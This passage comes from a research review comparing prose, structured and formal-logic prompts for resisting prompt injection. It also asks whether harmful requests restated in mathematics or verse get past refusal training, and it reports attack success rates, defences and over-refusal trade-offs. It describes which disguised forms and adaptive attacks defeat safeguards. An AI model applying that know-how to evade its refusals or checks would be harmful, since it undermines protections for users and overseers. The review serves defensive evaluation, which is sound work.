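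In a test of Llama 3 8B with only 15 handwritten prompts, attention to the overridden rule fell in all 32 layers under attack, as the theory would predict. But Xue and colleagues describe the connection to language models as correlational and warn against using the theory to draw firm conclusions about large ones. The theory also leaves out rules that a model learned during safety training, and rules containing "for all" or "there exists", such as the shop's original formula. And since the rules in the text experiments were in ordinary English, the results don't show whether a formula would hold a model's attention better than a sentence.

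### Structure, repetition and plain warnings

More direct evidence comes from experiments that attack the same task under different system prompts. None of the prompts states its rules in logic, but some add formal structure and others add sentences, so the results give some idea of which addition helps more.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested six open models on four tasks: classifying a text's sentiment, translating it, summarising it and answering questions about it. Each task had six versions of its instructions, making 144 combinations of model, task and instructions. The attacks were designed to make the model output a preset phrase instead of doing its task, so a program could score the results.

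The researchers mainly wanted to build a filter that predicts from a model's attention whether an injection will succeed. They also used these predictions to give each set of instructions a robustness score, which is 1 minus the average predicted probability of a successful attack. Across the 144 combinations, higher scores corresponded closely to lower measured attack success rates (a rank correlation of −0.99). The table shows the average score over the four tasks. Each level adds more structure or text to the prompt.

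| Instructions | Qwen3 0.6B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, in one block | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Separate roles for instructions and data | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Tags around the data | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Output anchors, or cues for the answer | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
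| Task restated after the data | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explicit safety constraint | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Separating the roles often made models slightly easier to attack. Tags and output anchors helped only some models. Prompts that restated the task and included an explicit safety constraint worked most consistently. In most combinations of model and task, the two strongest levels cut attack success by 30 to 70 percentage points compared with the plain instructions.

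Most of that gain came with the restatement, which raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.29, while the safety constraint added 0.01 to 0.09. The tags, the closest thing to formal notation in this experiment, did less than a sentence in ordinary language placed after the untrusted text. However, the experiment did not test the restatement without tags, so the two may work better together than either would alone.

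The largest model scored lowest with plain instructions and highest with the strongest ones. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at following instructions also follows injected ones unless the prompt makes the boundary clear. If so, a result for one prompt format and model may not hold for another, as Eliav found for sets of rules without an attacker.

These figures come from fixed attacks. In one setting, Qwen3 8B classifying sentiment with output anchors, the researchers also tried attacks that adapted to the defence and had access to the filter's internal scores. The attacks' success rate before filtering rose from 10 per cent to between 90 and 100 per cent. The researchers did not try adaptive attacks on the two strongest sets of instructions, which had stopped all 500 fixed attacks on the same task. A prompt that stops every fixed attack could therefore still fail against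 someone who studies it.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run commands on a computer and encounter injected instructions in files, program output and similar places. Across 19 models without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs, as judged by a model. The study then compared defences using five models and a set of tasks on which attacks had been especially successful.

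| Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Explicit instructions, repeated throughout the task | 14.3 |
| Labelled delimiters around outside text, with a reminder | 25.7 |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard, a separate safety classifier | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier | 44.0 |

The most effective defence put brackets around the user's task, told the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated a short reminder after every observation. Like the best prompts in BASIS, it combined structure, plain language and repetition, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

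Delimiters lowered attack success for all five models here, although tags had been unreliable in BASIS. One possible reason is that each delimited passage came with a reminder not to treat instructions inside it as commands, and this reminder may have caused much of the reduction. The attacks and tasks also differed between the two studies. Because several models were tested on fewer tasks with the prompt-based defences than without them, the reductions in the table are approximate.

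Better security did not always make the agents less useful. With the explicit instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks, perhaps because it wasted less effort on injected ones, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. Among other defences, Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, cut attack success from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two external gates on the agents' commands did not measurably reduce attack success, probably because free-form commands are much harder to police than a single function such as `pay_refund`.

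These results favour repeating a plain instruction after the customer's email over translating the shop's refund rule into logic. They show that repetition and explicit warnings help, but they don't rule out that a formula would help too.

### How much wording alone can matter

Any comparison between logic and prose also depends on how the prose rule is worded. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) tested five ways of telling a model where the user's text began and ended. Attack success ranged from 21.24 per cent with the best wording to 94.55 per cent with the worst. All five were prose defences, so whether a formula appeared to resist attack better than prose could have depended on which one it was compared with.

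Wording strongly affects compliance even without an attacker. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) gave coding agents the same policy as a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a conditional and a prohibition. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17.3 to 71.6 per cent depending on the style, and Claude Opus 5's from 64.2 to 78.0 per cent. A logical formula that beat one prose version of a rule by 20 percentage points therefore might not beat a better-worded version.

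Formal structure may be more useful for the untrusted text than for the rule. In *ToolHazard* (2026), injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools succeeded more often when that output was free-form text than when it was structured as JSON or YAML. The proposed explanation is that labelled fields make it clearer which text is data. If that is right, the shop might benefit from passing the customer's email to the model in a labelled field, even if the refund rule stayed in prose.

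### The nearest comparisons of prose and logic

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how well the same policy resists attack when written in prose, pseudo-code and logic. People who write axiom-style prompts often claim that they resist attack, but these prompts have not been tested this way either.

Sharma, Gupta and Grossman (2024), in *SPML*, designed a small programming language for system prompts, partly to remove ambiguity, but they did not test whether a chatbot resists attack better when its own instructions are in code. A developer writes a line such as `Chatbot.Response.Tone = ["polite", "professional"]`, and software checks it for errors. A language model then turns the code into ordinary sentences, and the chatbot receives only those. To detect attacks, the system also converts each user message into a similar structured form and compares it with the developer's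 definition. The experiments measured how well this detection worked.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) comes closest to comparing the rules themselves. In one version, a model read the whole written policy and answered questions about it. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 translated the policy into a logic program once, before any questions were asked. For each question, a model then only listed the facts, and a solver applied the rules. In the shop example, the model would record an order's age, condition and price type without seeing the refund rule.

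The researchers also rewrote each question in six ways, such as by making it wordier, angrier or more cheerful, or by adding distracting or misleading context. These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Policy | Prose: original | Prose: rewritten | Solver: original | Solver: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38 | 27 | 100 | 98 |
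| Income tax | 7 | 0 | 31 | 29 |
| Basketball transfers | 25 | 22 | 48 | 46 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 94 | 96 | 93 |

On baggage fees, rewriting the questions lowered the prose version's score by 11 points and the solver version's by two. The solver gave no advantage on workplace conduct, where the difficulty is mostly in judging the situation rather than combining rules. On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31 per cent with the solver. They all used the same translation of the policy, and rules missing from it are a likely cause.

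This evidence supports moving the rules out of the prompt rather than writing them there as logic. The figures for policies written as code also come from other studies, which used different models. The misleading context in the questions was not an attack, because nobody adjusted it after a failure or aimed it at a particular wrong answer, as a customer seeking a refund for order B would. An attacker could still mislead the solver version by getting the model to record a false fact.

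### A controlled comparison

A fair experiment would first have to make every version forbid the same thing. The shop's original formula, as noted earlier, grants refunds but doesn't forbid any. The sign ↔, "if and only if", fixes this by requiring a refund when the conditions hold and ruling it out when they don't. The versions might look like this:

```
Ordinary prose:  Refund an order if it was bought within 30 days and is
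                 unopened, unless it was on clearance.

Careful prose:   Refund an order if it was bought within 30 days, is
                 unopened and was not on clearance. Otherwise, do not
                 refund it.

Pseudo-code:     if within_30_days(x) and unopened(x) and not clearance(x):
                     refund(x)
                 else:
                     refuse(x)

Logic:           ∀x (Refund(x) ↔ (Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ ¬Clearance(x)))

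Control:         ⊡x (Refund(x) ⊙ (Within30Days(x) ⊗ Unopened(x) ⊗ ⊘Clearance(x)))
```

The careful prose version is included to separate the effect of clarity from the effect of notation. Ordinary prose leaves unclear whether clearance items can be refunded, so a formula could beat it just by settling that question. The control keeps the readable names but replaces the logical symbols with meaningless ones, as van Gassen did. If the control worked as well as the real formula, the model would be relying on the names or the unusual look of the line.

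All five versions should have the same position in the prompt and the same number of tokens, with neutral text such as opening hours added to the shorter ones. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several wordings of each version, because wording affected the earlier results so much. They should also run it without an attacker, since a model that misreads ∧ may refund order B even when no one is attacking it. Counting that refund as a successful attack would mistake a misreading of the rule for weak resistance.

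In a fair comparison of a rule written in logic with the same rule in prose, attackers should know the policy, adapt to the version they face, and get the same number of tries against each. Otherwise, the formula might do well only because existing attacks target prose. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that attacks on customer-service agents succeeded much less often when the attacking system lacked either knowledge of the policy or the component that analysed it.

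The experiment needs harmless cases as much as attacks, because an assistant that refused every refund would never pay one it shouldn't. These cases should be eligible orders, including some with emails that mention clearance for innocent reasons. A program should record which payments the assistant makes, because a model judge can miss successful attacks. In INFUSE, the single model judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators found that the agent had complied with an injection.

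The number of attempts determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose one version of the rule leads to forbidden refunds in 10 per cent of attacks and another in 15 per cent. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one, called the power of the test. For violation rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of attempts needed for each version is:

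```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025
  ≈ 680
```

The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Testing five versions would take about 3,400 attempts for each model. Telling 10 per cent from 20 per cent would take about 200 attempts per version, but telling 10 per cent from 12 per cent would take about 3,800.

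Smaller experiments can easily miss a useful improvement. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replayed the same 90 attacks on GPT-4o-mini in two agent programs, and 22.2 per cent succeeded in one and 17.8 per cent in the other. If the programs were equally vulnerable, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52), so the result doesn't settle whether they differ. With 90 independent attempts per version, the violation rate in the refund experiment would have to rise from 10 to about 26 per cent for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

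The attempts also have to be independent. If researchers try each of 34 attacks on 20 orders, they get 680 results, but an attack that works on one order will probably work on others. When each attack has m results with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of attempts is:

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 680 results carry about as much information as 142 independent ones. The researchers would need many different attacks, preferably from many attackers, not just many runs.

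If the logic version resisted attack better than ordinary prose but no better than careful prose, the benefit would come from removing the ambiguity, and the shop could get it by rewriting one sentence. If the logic version did better than both, and the control did not, the symbols themselves would be helping. A version that prevented forbidden refunds by also refusing eligible customers would only shift the loss from the shop to those customers.

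## Whether models refuse harmful requests written in symbols

In the third dispute, the user writes the request in formal notation, and the model has learned in training not to help with serious harm. *Logicbreaks* explained how added text can make a model skip a rule in its prompt. A request in an unusual form might get past a learned rule without added text, because the model doesn't connect it with the requests it learned to refuse.

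The proposed explanation is that a model may understand a harmful request written in symbols well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it. A model first learns from an enormous body of text that includes mathematics, logic and code. Developers then teach it to refuse, using a much smaller set of examples that are mostly in ordinary language. Researchers call the resulting problem mismatched generalisation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Jailbreak*, attribute the weakness they found to this gap between safety-training data and requests expressed in logic.

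Some of the best evidence that models can understand a harmful request without refusing it comes from requests in ordinary language. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful aims that the text either stated or only implied. In short prompts, the models responded safely to every stated aim but to only 55 per cent of the implied ones. Failure to understand doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS 20B worked out implied harmless aims in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, but in the longest prompts it responded safely to only 40 to 53 per cent of the implied harmful ones. The scoring was lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harm.

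### Plain and formal requests compared

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested 159 harmful requests in three forms: in plain language, with mathematical notation added, and fully restated in formal terms. Across eight models, the average attack success rate was 10.0 per cent for plain language and 46.3 per cent for full restatement. Only four of the models were tested with added notation, and their averages were 8.0 per cent for plain language, 11.0 per cent for added notation and 56.2 per cent for full restatement. A second set of 100 requests gave a similar pattern.

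This is good evidence that notation alone is not the cause of the attack's success. If mathematical signs were enough to stop a model from refusing, adding them to a plain request should have worked far more often. Adding them lowered attack success from 10.7 to 1.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but raised it from 12.6 to 22.9 per cent with GPT-4o mini, so the effect of notation isn't always negligible. The experiment did not test requests restated just as thoroughly in prose, so it can't show whether the formal language contributed anything beyond the restatement.

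GPT-5 did better than the older OpenAI model but remained vulnerable. Its average rate rose from 2.5 per cent for plain requests to 24.3 per cent for formal ones, and from 5.0 to 41.7 per cent on the second set. A filter blocked some requests before they reached GPT-5, which may partly explain its better results. Newer models were not always safer, since Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average rate of the eight models for formal requests, at 61.6 per cent. Vicuna 13B, an old model with weak mathematics, showed the smallest rise, from 22.0 to 35.7 per cent. This fits the proposed explanation, because a model must be able to interpret a request to comply with it.

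Zhang and colleagues caution that the formal prompts also differed from the others in length, complexity and formatting. One language model judged all the responses, and no human checked its judgments. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

### The same weakness in verse

Poetry is a useful comparison because it is an unusual form without logical symbols. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on 25 models. Harmful requests succeeded 62 per cent of the time as handcrafted poems, and about 43 per cent of the time when the researchers converted a standard set of 1,200 requests into verse. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticizes the researchers for withholding the poems and links to a rebuttal.

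*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studied one open model, Qwen3 14B, more closely. Attacks succeeded 10.44 per cent of the time in prose and 46.92 per cent of the time in verse. These rates are almost the same as those for plain and formal requests, but this is probably a coincidence because the models, requests and judges differed. The model's attention patterns distinguished verse from prose very accurately, but they did not reliably predict whether the model would answer a given poem harmfully. No single feature of verse accounted for the effect.

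Together, these results suggest that models are worse at refusing harmful requests written in unfamiliar forms generally. A filter for logical symbols would miss the poems and block harmless uses of logic, such as the shop's manager asking a model to check the refund formula.

### What a successful attack obtains

An answer that the judge counts as harmful may still be wrong. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed questions with answers they could check. They made models treat harmless subjects such as school mathematics as forbidden, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the answers with those of the unrestricted model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

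```
jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy
```

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered. Suppose a model is normally right 90 per cent of the time. A jailbreak gets it to answer half the questions, and 63 per cent of those answers are correct. The tax is 30 per cent, because 63 is 30 per cent lower than 90. The attack's success rate is 50 per cent, but only about 32 per cent of attempts produce a correct answer.

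Some of the eight jailbreaks in the study barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92 per cent. None of the eight was a formal restatement. Since the judge in the experiment on formal requests gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the 46.3 per cent it counted as successful could include many answers of little use to an attacker.

Developers can't rely on this loss of accuracy for protection, because it shrinks as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent when it reasoned at maximum length.

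### Recovering the plain meaning first

The most direct defence is to restate a request in ordinary language and then check the restatement. Zhang and colleagues propose having a second model restate the request before it reaches the main model, and a conventional safety classifier judge the result. They did not build or test this system.

There is a good argument for having a model restate the request in plain language. If a request contains enough information for the main model to answer it, an equally capable model should be able to work out what it means. A smaller model might fail to understand harmful requests that the main model can answer. The restatement could also leave out the harmful part, much as models lose a negation when they translate prose into logic. PL-Guard would face the same problem, since its rules depend on a model's estimate of whether a request is harmful.

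*SAID* (2025) describes a working defense that needs no extra training. The model first extracts the main aims of a request. The system then sends each aim back to the model with a fixed safety prefix in front, and rejects the original request if the model refuses any of them. This makes it harder to hide one harmful aim among several harmless ones, but a single mistaken refusal blocks a legitimate request.

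Intention analysis, a simpler method, prompts the model to identify a request's intent before answering. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other defences on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in altered forms that each model refused (higher is better) and the percentage of difficult but harmless requests it refused (lower is better). The last three defences require training.

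| Defence | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: harmless | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 22.7 | 29.4 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| Intention analysis | 43.2 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 83.0 |
| RATIONAL (safety reasoning) | 59.0 | 87.9 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 64.3 |
| A-GCRT | 46.7 | 17.4 | 42.2 | 38.9 |

Intention analysis roughly doubled how often both models refused harmful requests, but it more than doubled how often they refused harmless ones. Much of its benefit may therefore come from making the models more cautious in general.

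### Prompting the model to consider safety

In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a safety reminder helps models refuse harmful requests written as mathematics. They gave 20 such requests to GPT-4o and to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. They then repeated the test with an instruction to consider whether the request might be unsafe and, if so, to explain why and refuse. The share of safe answers rose from 0 to 60 per cent for GPT-4o and from 15 to 80 per cent for o1-preview.

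The improvement is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because a result of 60 per cent on 20 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 39 to 78 per cent. The researchers did not test the reminder on harmless mathematics problems, so it might have made the models refuse those as well. When they gave Llama 3 8B a similar instruction with requests in prose, safe responses to harmful requests rose from 76.7 to 84.8 per cent, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 79.0 to 53.3 per cent.

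The reminder's success suggests that the models could often recognise the harm but did not look for it while solving a mathematics problem. Fu and colleagues found something similar when they varied how much a model reasoned. In the longest prompts, GPT-OSS 120B responded safely to 12 per cent of implied harmful aims at low effort and 63 per cent at high effort. With more reasoning, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B

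failed to recognise the harm in 13.0 per cent of responses, down from 72.7 per cent. The share in which it warned the user but still complied fell less, from 20.3 to 10.0 per cent. Longer reasoning therefore helps mostly with noticing harm, and it takes more computing time on every request.

### Training models to look past the form

Training can make this habit more reliable than a prompt does. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down the intent of every request before answering, using only 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones. These are the success rates, in per cent, of one automated attack:

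| Model | No defence | Prompted to identify intent | Trained to identify intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 60 | 40 |

Prompting Qwen to write down the intent of a request barely helped, because a model that misreads a disguised request also writes down the wrong intent. Training helped all three models. But this comparison included only attacks in ordinary language. Yeo and colleagues left out encoded requests because those succeeded less than half the time even without a defence.

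If a model sees formal logic only in harmful training examples, it may learn to refuse any request written in formal logic. Wu and colleagues avoid this by putting 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven unusual forms, so the model can't tell from the form whether to refuse. They also train the model to write out each request in plain language before responding to it. Qwen refused 43.6 per cent of altered harmful requests when trained with the shared forms alone, 47.5 per cent when trained only to write out the plain request, and 63.6 per cent when trained with both.

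That version still refused 69.7 per cent of the difficult harmless requests, so the researchers developed two variants. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training in which the harmless requests appear in their ordinary form. A-GCRT instead rewards the model for treating all forms of a request alike. It computes a score *s* for each form, which is positive if the model leans towards refusing and negative if it leans towards answering, and adds two terms to the usual training loss:

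```
loss = usual loss + λ × (variance of s + γ × penalty)

penalty = max(0, m − average s)    for a harmful request
          max(0, m + average s)    for a harmless request
```

λ and γ weight the two terms, and *m* is how far the average should be from zero. Suppose *m* is 5 and a harmless request has scores of −6, −5 and +2 in three forms. The average is −3, so the penalty is 2. The variance is about 12.7, mostly because of the +2 for the form that the model would refuse. Lowering that score towards the other two reduces both terms. If the rule had only the variance term, a model could satisfy it by refusing everything.

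On Qwen, A-GCRT was the only defence in the comparison that made the model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the original did. On Llama, it slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Averaged over three models, attacks in 15 forms absent from the training succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time without a defence, 12.4 per cent with A-GCRT and 9.7 per cent with WIFA-Boost. This is encouraging for formal requests because it shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in forms it wasn't trained on. However, the average doesn't show how well the defences work on requests written in logic, and all three models were small.

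Training a model to reason about safety has produced less consistent results. Qwen trained with RATIONAL, one such method, refused 87.9 per cent of the harmless requests in the table. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model on requests with implied harmful aims. In the first version, safe responses rose from 34.2 to 82.3 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent. In the second, safe responses rose to 55.0 per cent and refusals of harmless requests to 36.4 per cent. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that a model must learn to consider a harmful reading of a request without letting that reading decide the answer.

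Training that makes a model safer on prose requests may not make it safer on symbolic ones. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to analyse requests step by step, which raised its rate of safe responses to harmful prose requests to 90.5 per cent and its rate of answering harmless ones to the same figure. Their trained models still did not defend adequately against harmful requests written as mathematics. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal, including one based on reasoning. No method did all three of the following: spread refusal beyond a few fragile components of the model, preserve its general abilities, and leave its behavior easy to correct.

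### Current models and the missing test

Developers report progress against jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. Safety instructions in its system prompt helped, as the reminder did in 2024. None of these figures separates symbolic requests from the rest, so they don't show whether the gap between formal and plain requests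 has closed.

To find out, researchers would need to give current models the same harmful requests in four forms: plain prose, plain prose with notation added, a thorough restatement in prose, and a thorough restatement in formal logic. All four should be the same length and come with the same instructions. Researchers should also test matching harmless requests in each form, to see whether a model that refuses the formal versions does so because of the harm or because of the logic. Relevant experts should check a sample of the answers for usefulness as well as harm.

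If the two thorough restatements succeeded equally often, the symbols would not matter, and developers should train models on a wide range of forms. If the formal restatement succeeded more often, safety training would need more examples in logic, both harmful and harmless. The researchers should also ask each model, in a separate conversation, to restate the formal request in plain words. If a model could do so but still complied with the request, it would benefit from checking the plain version before answering. If it complied but could not restate the request, a more capable model would need to do the check.

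Researchers could then use the same requests to test the defences against attackers who adapt to them. They should keep some notations out of the training data, because Vassilev's point about disguised intent applies to new notations as well as new wording.
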